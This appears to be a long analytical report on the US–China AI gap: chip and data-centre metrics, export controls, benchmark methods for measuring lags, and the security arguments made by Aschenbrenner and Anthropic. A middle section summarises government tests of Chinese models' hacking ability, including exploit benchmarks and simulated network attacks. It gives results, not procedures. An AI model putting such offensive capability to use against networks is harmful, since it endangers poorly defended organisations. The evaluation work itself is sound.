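# The AI gap between the United States and China: whether it is a security problem, and what counts of data centres and computing power show about a race

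## The two countries, their AI industries and the basic terms

The United States and China develop most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 50 notable new models from American organisations in 2025, 30 from Chinese ones and 5 from third-placed South Korea. China's best models trail the American ones by several months or more, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Many American officials and AI companies treat that gap as a matter of national security, and both they and their critics cite figures for data centres, megawatts and chips. This report asks whether being behind in AI endangers a state, and whether counts of data centres and chips can show who is ahead or whether there is a race at all.

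### Making and running a model

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It consists of a vast set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. In *training*, software uses data to adjust the parameters repeatedly until the outputs improve. Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a large body of text, images and other material. In post-training, developers refine it for particular tasks, for instance by rewarding good answers. According to Stanford HAI, leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) for more than 100 days, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish such details for several of their largest systems.

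*Inference* is running the finished model for users. Every chatbot reply is inference, and so is every step an AI agent takes in a task. A single reply uses very little energy compared with a training run, but a widely used model produces so many replies that, within months, inference can use more energy in total than training did.

Training and running AI models both take a huge amount of arithmetic, done on specialised chips, and *compute* is the computing power used for it. A developer that doubles its compute can, in principle, train a bigger model, train the same model on more data, or finish training in half the time. Once the model is released, the doubled compute can serve twice as many users or let the model work longer on each problem. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon design most of the rest. Almost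 none of these designers manufacture chips themselves, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes virtually every leading AI chip.

Chips differ a great deal in speed, so a plain count of them misleads. The usual remedy is the *H100-equivalent* (H100e), which takes one Nvidia chip, the H100, as its yardstick. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses this formula:

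H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Speed here means 8-bit arithmetic operations per second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit is a little crude because it measures a chip's theoretical peak speed and ignores memory and the connections between chips, both of which affect how fast a real model trains. Stanford HAI puts the world's total at about 17.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, after growth of roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022. These figures are based on company revenues and analysts' reports, so they are more reliable for the trend than for the exact amount.

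The chips sit in data centres, some of which are very large. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the site's cost at $32 billion.

*IT power* is the electric power, in megawatts (MW), that a data centre can supply to its computers, excluding cooling. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* have a total IT power of 15,100 MW, or 19,600 MW when cooling and other overheads are included. The overhead at individual sites ranges from 20% to 50%, so comparing one site's IT power with another's total power produces a sizeable error. Both figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because equipment sits idle or needs maintenance.

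Developers can also use *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, to gain capabilities without the computing power that first produced them. A developer might put a million programming problems to a competitor's model, collect the answers and train its own model on them. An Anthropic report attributes large-scale campaigns of this kind to several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, and Chan notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar ones. The companies making these accusations compete with the ones they accuse. Chan still takes the campaigns seriously, but doubts that they fully explain China's progress, because distillation improves a model only up to a point and Chinese researchers publish real innovations of their own.

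An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. One example is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Airbnb, the American lodging company, relies heavily on it for its customer service agent. Most of the top American models are closed, meaning customers pay to use them over the internet and never receive the parameters. Exceptions include Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron models. Users of an open-weight model avoid the cost of training it, but they still need chips for inference.

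### The companies

The leading American developers are OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta and xAI, the maker of Grok and now part of SpaceX, also train large models. Cloud companies own most of the hardware and rent much of it out. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and two of the developers, Google and Meta, together held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In April 2026 Chan put the spending plans of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet at $650 billion for that year.

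Two of China's main AI developers are large internet companies. ByteDance owns TikTok and makes the Doubao models. Alibaba, known for online shopping, also runs a major cloud business and makes the Qwen models. The other three are start-ups: DeepSeek, Moonshot (the Kimi models) and Z.ai (the GLM models). All five have less money than their American competitors. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

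The telecommunications company Huawei is China's main designer of AI chips, which it calls Ascend. Cambricon is a smaller rival. Before 2023 Nvidia had 90% or more of the Chinese market for AI chips. In 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of it, and about half of those came from Huawei. The difficulty is manufacturing, because the foundries that make advanced chips in China, chiefly SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. These machines print circuits onto silicon and come from one Dutch company, ASML. The Chinese foundries push older machines past their intended limits, so they throw away more faulty chips and pay more for each good one. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, but each is much weaker than a current Nvidia chip. The H100e adjusts for such differences when chips are counted.

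### Export controls

*Export controls* are US and allied rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad set in October 2022. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes their logic as a cascade that denies China the chips, then the tools for making them, then the parts for those tools. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces how Nvidia and the bureau then responded to each other. Nvidia designed weaker chips for China that fell just under the limits, including the H800, which DeepSeek used. The bureau restricted those in October 2023, and Nvidia brought out another, the H20. In December 2024 the bureau added the fast memory that AI chips need. The second Trump administration began to require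 a licence for the H20 in 2025, then approved sales that August in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025 President Trump announced that China could buy the H200, at that time Nvidia's second-best AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials now judge applications case by case instead of presuming a refusal, and a seller may ship to China at most half of what it ships to American customers. The government also collects a 25% import tariff on chips that pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains.

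Until November 2026, it was unsettled whether US rules allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips that they were barred from buying. *Remote access* means using chips in a data centre abroad through a rented cloud service. The bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity did not count as an export, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. A rule that took effect on 19 November now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, by a calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Trade in the H200 has also stalled, only partly because of US policy. Nvidia said on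 17 November that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, without explaining why. Beijing restricts imports of the H200 to steer Chinese companies towards domestic processors, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Congress may tighten US restrictions further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills, none of them yet law, to the annual defence act. One would bar sales of the generation after the H200 for at least 18 months.

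### From buildings to power over a rival

A figure about data centres is relevant to national security only if several conditions hold, any of which can fail: the buildings must have electricity, the electricity must run chips, the chips must be used for AI models, the state must use those models, and that use must give it power over a rival.

Stanford HAI reproduces a count of data centres in 2025 that lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. The count is a poor measure of AI capacity because it includes data centres of every kind and ignores their size. Even sites built for AI range from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW. Power capacity is a better measure, but the compute each megawatt supports varies. The best chips now perform about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago, and Huawei's large systems draw more power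 than comparable American ones for the same work. A megawatt in China may therefore support less compute than a megawatt in the United States.

The number of chips in a country does not by itself show how capable its models are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many large machines are open to remote users, so the location of the hardware does not determine who benefits from it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes owning chips from using them, since a developer may use chips that belong to someone else, dividing them among research, training and inference. Skill also matters. Chinese companies rely heavily on designs that activate only part of the model for each token, which reduces the compute needed for a reply. Chan thinks that such savings, together with smuggled chips, rented compute and distillation, probably explain how Chinese companies have stayed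 close behind American ones with so much less hardware.

Industry produced more than nine in ten of the notable models of 2025, so before a ministry or an army can use a company's model, it has to obtain the model, adapt it to its own work and come to trust it. Governments also differ in what they want from AI. In Chan's reading, Chinese policymakers care less about building a machine with general human-level intelligence than about spreading AI through factories, hospitals and public services, although the country's military and security agencies have long sought it for attack and defence. A state that adopts a slightly weaker model quickly could benefit more than one that adopts the best model slowly.

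The strongest versions of the security argument depend on a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on another despite resistance. Whether a lead of some months could ever be that large depends on things that can't be determined from a count of megawatts alone: what the stronger models can do, how fast the other state catches up, and what defences it already has, including nuclear weapons.

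## What an AI gap is and how it is measured

The phrase "AI gap" covers at least four things. A *score gap* is the difference between the test results of the two countries' best models. A *capability lead* is the number of months by which one country's best model is ahead of the other's. A *resource gap* is a difference in what goes into AI, such as chips, electricity, money and researchers. A *use gap* is a difference in how much firms, public services and armed forces use AI.

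A country can be ahead on one of these kinds of gap and behind on another, and even measures of a single kind can favour different countries. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but American developers have many times more computing power. Stanford HAI's AI Index puts the United States first in private investment and China first in research publications and robots, according to Caixin Global (2026). Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often confuse one kind of gap with another, for instance by treating China's electricity supply as if it were already usable computing power.

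Use does not follow scores closely either. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Polsia, a San Francisco start-up that automates other companies' work, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its tasks to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. Its founder, Ben Cera, would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. In a test described in the same article, seven models each built a website for a fictional coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.35 with OpenAI's budget model GPT-5.6 Luna and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. A higher score makes little difference on a job this easy, so a buyer can choose on price. Among consumers, though, the United States is well ahead. ChatGPT has more than twice as many users in a week as ByteDance's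 chatbot has in a month.

### From test scores to months

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score a model. No single benchmark covers everything, and different models often sit different tests, so evaluators need a way to combine the results. They have borrowed one from school examinations, called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, treats each model as a student and each task as a question. CAISI (2026) uses the simplest version of the formula:

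probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of passes and failures.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and its slope, which is how sharply scores rise as models become more able. Each model gets one overall score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

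To turn these numbers into months, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on a given day and finds when the best American model was last at that level, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. For example, GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, so the lag at that point was 14 months. Epoch AI repeats the calculation for every day because the lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

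Estimates from later in 2026 are close to that average. 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that publishes on AI risk, puts China's best models six and a half months behind. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) cites an Epoch AI comparison that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

American officials and companies often put the US lead at six to nine months. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, used that range to argue that every month counts. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, gave the same range on the Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Sasha Baker, who holds the equivalent post at OpenAI, offered around six months as a best guess. Neither Chhabra nor Baker explained a method, so their figures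 add little independent support to Epoch AI's. Anthropic also campaigns for export controls, and a valuable lead that could easily be lost is a convenient argument for them. But both companies have information that Epoch AI lacks about how good their unreleased models are.

All of these figures are less precise than they look. The ECI score of DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, has a confidence interval of 141.0 to 147.2. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a six-point interval represents roughly five months of progress. An average over many models and many days is much steadier, but a claim that one new model has cut the lead from six months to five deserves little confidence.

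*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of gap. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach what the leader has now. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, its provisional ECI score fell between those of two OpenAI models, which gave a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. But Anthropic had already announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, with a much higher estimated score. The Chinese trend line reaches that score in March 2027, so the forward-looking gap is 11 months, with a range of roughly nine to 14.

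For national security, the forward-looking number is often the one that matters, because a defence ministry wants to know when a rival will have a particular capability. It is less certain because it is a forecast. 80,000 Hours treats the two numbers as the same when it advises readers that if something about American AI worries them today, they should expect the same from China in about six months. That is right only if Chinese developers make the same progress as quickly as American developers did.

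### Why "2.7%" and "six months" can both be right

The AI Index of April 2026 put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and Caixin Global reported near parity. The percentage appears to come from Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

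This division is misleading because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between ratings are meaningful. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, no prediction about any vote would change, but the percentage gap would fall to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000, the percentage gap would be 8.4%. Calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C is the same mistake, because the ratio changes when both temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit.

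What the 39 points do mean follows from the rating formula:

chance that users prefer the American model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Leaving ties aside, Arena's users prefer the American model about 56% of the time and the Chinese one about 44%. The American advantage is real but modest, and it reflects what those users ask for and which answers they like. Someone who wants help with an email may not notice a difference that matters a great deal to someone writing an operating system.

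CAISI reports its results on a scale with the same spacing, where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In spring 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. Dividing 460 by 800, the method that seems to have produced the 2.7%, would give a gap of 58%.

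Percentages and months also measure the gap in different directions on the same graph. If a line shows the best American score over time, the best Chinese model is a point below it. The score gap is the vertical distance from the point up to the line, and the lag in months is the horizontal distance back to the line. On the ECI, where the line rises by 14 points a year, a seven-month lag is a score gap of about eight points, or roughly 5% of a score of 150. Likewise, Arena's 39-point gap would be a six-month lead if the best American rating had taken six months to rise by the last 39 points.

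The steepness of the line therefore affects the lag as much as the follower's progress does. Epoch AI (2026) found that since January the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight ECI points and four months. At the usual 14 points a year, eight points would be a lag of nearly seven months. The closed models must recently have improved much faster than usual, so the short lag is partly a result of American acceleration, though it could be mistaken for China catching up.

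News reports of record lows are even harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, a record low, down from 9% in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported "around 3 percent" as the lowest on record, although the AI Index had published a lower number in April. A month later, the best American model scored 65 on another widely used index and the best Chinese model scored 47, a difference of 38% by the same arithmetic. These numbers come from different tests and scales, so they do not form a trend.

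### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. Both sets of scores can be accurate, because the estimates differ mostly due to the choice of tests. CAISI settled on its tests before seeing any results and included some that DeepSeek had not reported, on which the model did much worse. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

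CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, finds that the model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from six months before, in general ability and Claude Opus 4.6, from four months before, in hacking ability. Some of the scores behind the two assessments are below, in per cent.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (US) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC: school mathematics competition | 96.4 | 96.4 | 95.5 |
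| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 95.5 | 90.4 | 91.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairs to public software | 81.0 | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| PortBench: rewriting a program in another language | 78.0 | 43.8 | 41.7 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 70.5 | 32 | 39.3 |

China has caught up or is far behind, depending on the row. The models score nearly full marks in mathematics, so that test can no longer separate them. Small differences in score near the top of a scale also hide larger differences in error rate. On the science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores only five points below GPT-5.5 but makes twice as many mistakes. The Chinese models do badly on PortBench, a private test whose tasks no developer could have trained on. The gap is just as wide on CTF-Archive, which is public, so the PortBench result is not good evidence that the Chinese models memorised the public tests. The difficulty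 of the tests probably explains at least part of the pattern.

Hacking is the AI ability that governments have tested most closely. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open-weight models with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched American models from four months earlier on short exercises, and one from almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

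The two governments then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies heavily on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

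The testers also tried the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company. But even though Kimi K3 trails the best American models, one success in ten is enough to make it a danger to small, badly defended networks.

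A month later Z.ai announced that its new GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well models work with software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The claim got a lot of attention, but Mythos 5 scored much higher on ExploitBench, with 78.0% against 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Those figures are also Z.ai's own, and Noahpinion reports them alongside the CyberGym scores. In a six-hour trial GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

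A lead of 0.7 points on one test would mean little in any case, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that CyberGym does not measure the discovery of new flaws. The test's own paper reports 759 crashes, which manual checking narrowed to nine confirmed, previously unknown flaws. But outside evidence does support part of Z.ai's case. GLM-5.3 ranked second behind Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA. GLM-5.3 may well be near the frontier in programming but well short of it in building attacks.

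### Unreleased models and the choice of tests

Nearly all these comparisons count from the day a model becomes public, and American companies often have better models in-house. The clearest case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had access to in February 2026. The company held it back over fears about hacking and announced it only in April, so dating the model from its announcement understates the American lead by about two months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch AI's seven for this reason, on the view that Chinese developers tend to release their models quickly. The total of nine months is the top of the officials' range. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Z.ai, made a similar point in January, against his own side's interest, when he said the gap "may in fact be widening" (quoted in eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations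 in Global AI Race*, 2026).

Whether to add those months depends on what the comparison is for. An assessment of military risk should probably include them, because a developer can already use an unreleased model to help write the next one or to search for flaws in a rival's software. Hospitals and factories get no benefit from the model until it is released, so a comparison of what businesses can buy should leave those months out.

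The choice of tests can change the estimated gap by more than two months. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 tests, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Vision and agent tasks made up 24 of the 35, while none tested hacking and hardly any tested advanced mathematics. Developers can also tune a model to do well on well-known tests without making it much better at anything else. This is one of several explanations scaling01 offers for the recent speed of Chinese progress on those tests.

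Even an independent index depends on someone's choice of what to include. The testing company Artificial Analysis averages several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 was only about one and a half months behind on that index, compared with about five on the ECI. Agent work and short programming tasks, at which Kimi K3 is strong, made up 58% of the index. Kimi K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

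Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 led the same index with 60 in July 2026, and that the top three models, including Kimi K3, were within three points of each other. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. This widening of about 15 points overstates how much ground China lost, because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests in between. Chinese models do worse on some of the new ones, including a measure of how often a model makes things up. Kimi K3.1 Pro is unlikely to be ten points worse than its predecessor, so much of the fall must come from the new scale. Some of the widening is real, since Artificial Analysis already had Claude Opus 5 at 63 by August, before the main change of tests.

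Other errors make China look further behind than it is. A model's score depends on how well the testers set it up, and testers know some models better than others. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written for it. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI and UK AISI also switch off some of the American models' safeguards before testing. That is the right way to measure the most a model can do, but it overstates what an ordinary customer could get from it.

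Price also complicates the comparison, because evaluators usually allow every model the same amount of text to work with, and that text costs far less with some Chinese models. One run on UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 70 attempts with the Chinese model for each attempt with the American one. The extra attempts could make up for a good part of a lag measured in months if success is partly luck, but they would not help if the weaker model always gets stuck at the same step.

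## The argument from projected AI capability to national security

A lag of some months in writing software or attacking networks would not by itself upset the balance between two nuclear-armed states. Officials and AI companies who call the gap a security problem are mostly thinking of systems they expect within the next few years. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI capability will keep rising as recent trends project.
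2. Capability at the projected level converts into military, intelligence and economic power.
3. The leading country can use that power before the follower catches up.
4. The rival would use such power to harm others.

If all four are true, a rival's lead is a threat. A lead over the rival that is too small is also a threat, because a theft or a single breakthrough could wipe it out and because developers who fear being overtaken may skimp on safety.

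The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who is 80% sure of each one, given those before it, should be only about 41% sure of all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Supporters can answer that a 41% chance of domination by a hostile state, or even a 5% chance, justifies expensive precautions. That's fair, but the precautions must also work and reduce the risk by enough to justify their cost, and the four premises don't establish either point.

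### From an essay to government policy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known early form in his long essay "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, is about *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and over 3,000 tanks.

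In this comparison, a two-year lead is worth 20 years of ordinary progress only if military technology advances ten times as fast as usual, and a six-month lead only if the technology advances 40 times as fast. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further and writes that a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. More than 400 years separate those two armies, so his comparison implies progress at well over 100 times the normal pace. He probably means it as an illustration and not an estimate, but neither comparison describes what a lead of a few months or years is worth at today's pace.

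Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China had a clear path to catching up with the United States. He thought it could build power stations faster, manufacture adequate chips on older machines and steal American algorithms. His view on chips looks wrong so far, since Chinese developers have plenty of electricity but too few good chips. He had also just founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI, which stood to gain if AI progressed as fast as he predicted, though not obviously from a hard line on China.

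The most detailed recent version of this argument is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026). Anthropic expects that by 2028 AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center", and the paper describes two scenarios for that year.

In the good scenario, the US government has tightened chip controls, disrupted distillation and promoted American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a model with a major new ability in 2028, China doesn't have an equivalent until 2029 or 2030. American defenders use their better models to remove the footholds that Chinese hackers rely on, and the US has enough leverage to get China to cooperate on AI safety.

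In the bad scenario, the government has done little, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys its slightly weaker models faster, so it gains more from them militarily and economically. Its hackers have gained access to essential infrastructure in most countries, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres running cheap Chinese models have spread, particularly in poorer countries.

The present gap is roughly a few months, so Anthropic would regard it as a failure if it lasted until 2028. That is a much more demanding standard than staying ahead, and the company gives no calculation showing that a lead of 12 to 24 months is achievable or enough. The two scenarios also leave out some plausible futures. Chinese chipmakers might improve despite tighter controls, AI progress might slow, or the United States might have a two-year lead in models and still adopt them more slowly than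 China. Anthropic pairs strong policy with every good result and inaction with every bad one, which makes the policy look more decisive than it may be.

Anthropic is more cautious than Aschenbrenner on one point. It expects a continuing contest and rejects the idea of a race that one side wins for good. This view is more consistent with a lead that gives bargaining power than with one that ends the contest.

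Anthropic has an obvious interest in its recommendations. Chinese companies sell cheaper substitutes for its models, and the paper recommends that the government deny them chips, punish them for distillation and help American AI companies win foreign customers. But Anthropic has also accepted some cost for its position. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies anywhere that have majority owners based in China or other restricted countries, according to *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), Senate subcommittee testimony by Anthropic's head of national security.

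By September 2026 senior members of the US government were making the argument much more briefly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles AI relations with Beijing, told a Breitbart News event on 8 September that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter". He suggested that the large US defence budget would not protect the country. President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" that same month while rejecting calls to slow AI development, as quoted in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). A week after the Breitbart event, a member of a House committee suggested that it did not matter who developed superintelligence first. Bessent replied that it made a big difference whether good or bad people had the technology, according to etnet's *貝森特強調美國須保持對華AI技術領先* (2026), a Hong Kong news report.

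The administration had other reasons to talk this way. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* suggests that Bessent was addressing Americans who object to large data centres near their homes. In late August, Trump had warned that the backlash against these projects could give China the upper hand. A summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping was also due on 24 September, and negotiators like to appear determined. But Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported that Bessent had already raised the concern in June, when he called China getting ahead the biggest AI risk for the United States.

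### How forecasters project AI capability

Forecasters who expect superhuman AI within a few years rely mainly on scaling laws, the length of tasks models can complete, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

A *scaling law* is a regularity in how models improve with more computing power and data. In its simplest form:

error = a × compute^(−b)

Researchers fit the constants a and b to past training runs. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11%. Amodei points to more than a decade of evidence for such laws and thinks another year or two of the same trend will probably produce his country of geniuses.

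The law alone does not establish that conclusion. It usually predicts a model's error in guessing the next piece of a text, and no formula converts that error into skill at designing a drone or finding a submarine. The law also gives no dates. To get one, a forecaster must assume a growth rate for *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Supporters of the security argument disagree about how much each factor contributes. Aschenbrenner attributes at least half of progress to algorithms, while Anthropic attributes most of it to using more compute. Chip controls would hold China back more if Anthropic is right, because a government can stop a shipment of chips more easily than the spread of an idea.

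METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a human would need for it, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Forecasters assume that this length will keep doubling at regular intervals. If it is now eight hours, it would need to double about eight times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. That would take two years and eight months if each doubling takes four months, or four years and eight months if each takes seven.

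The starting point is also open to dispute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such extrapolations with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the charts imply. The length of task at which AI succeeded 80% of the time inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than projected. Naam attributes this to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

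The length of the tasks AI can complete also depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on certain software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the predicted length fell to roughly hours or days. This suggests that progress will be uneven across national security uses. An attacker can test whether a piece of hacking code works and throw away the failures, so the longer figures may be a reasonable guide to hacking. They may be a poor guide to military planning, because a general can't test campaigns and discard the ones that fail.

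Naam's data weigh against simple extrapolation, but METR concluded in its latest report, of 5 November, that Anthropic's progress had sped up sharply. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It used an internal Anthropic measure that combines many test results into one score. The score had been rising by about 15 points a year and has risen by about 29 a year since October 2025, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the tests' difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

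METR guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone has raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. The same calculation gives less than 1.1 times with METR's lowest alternative estimate and about 2.5 times with its highest. The main figure also relies on models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence.

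### The forecasts of November 2026

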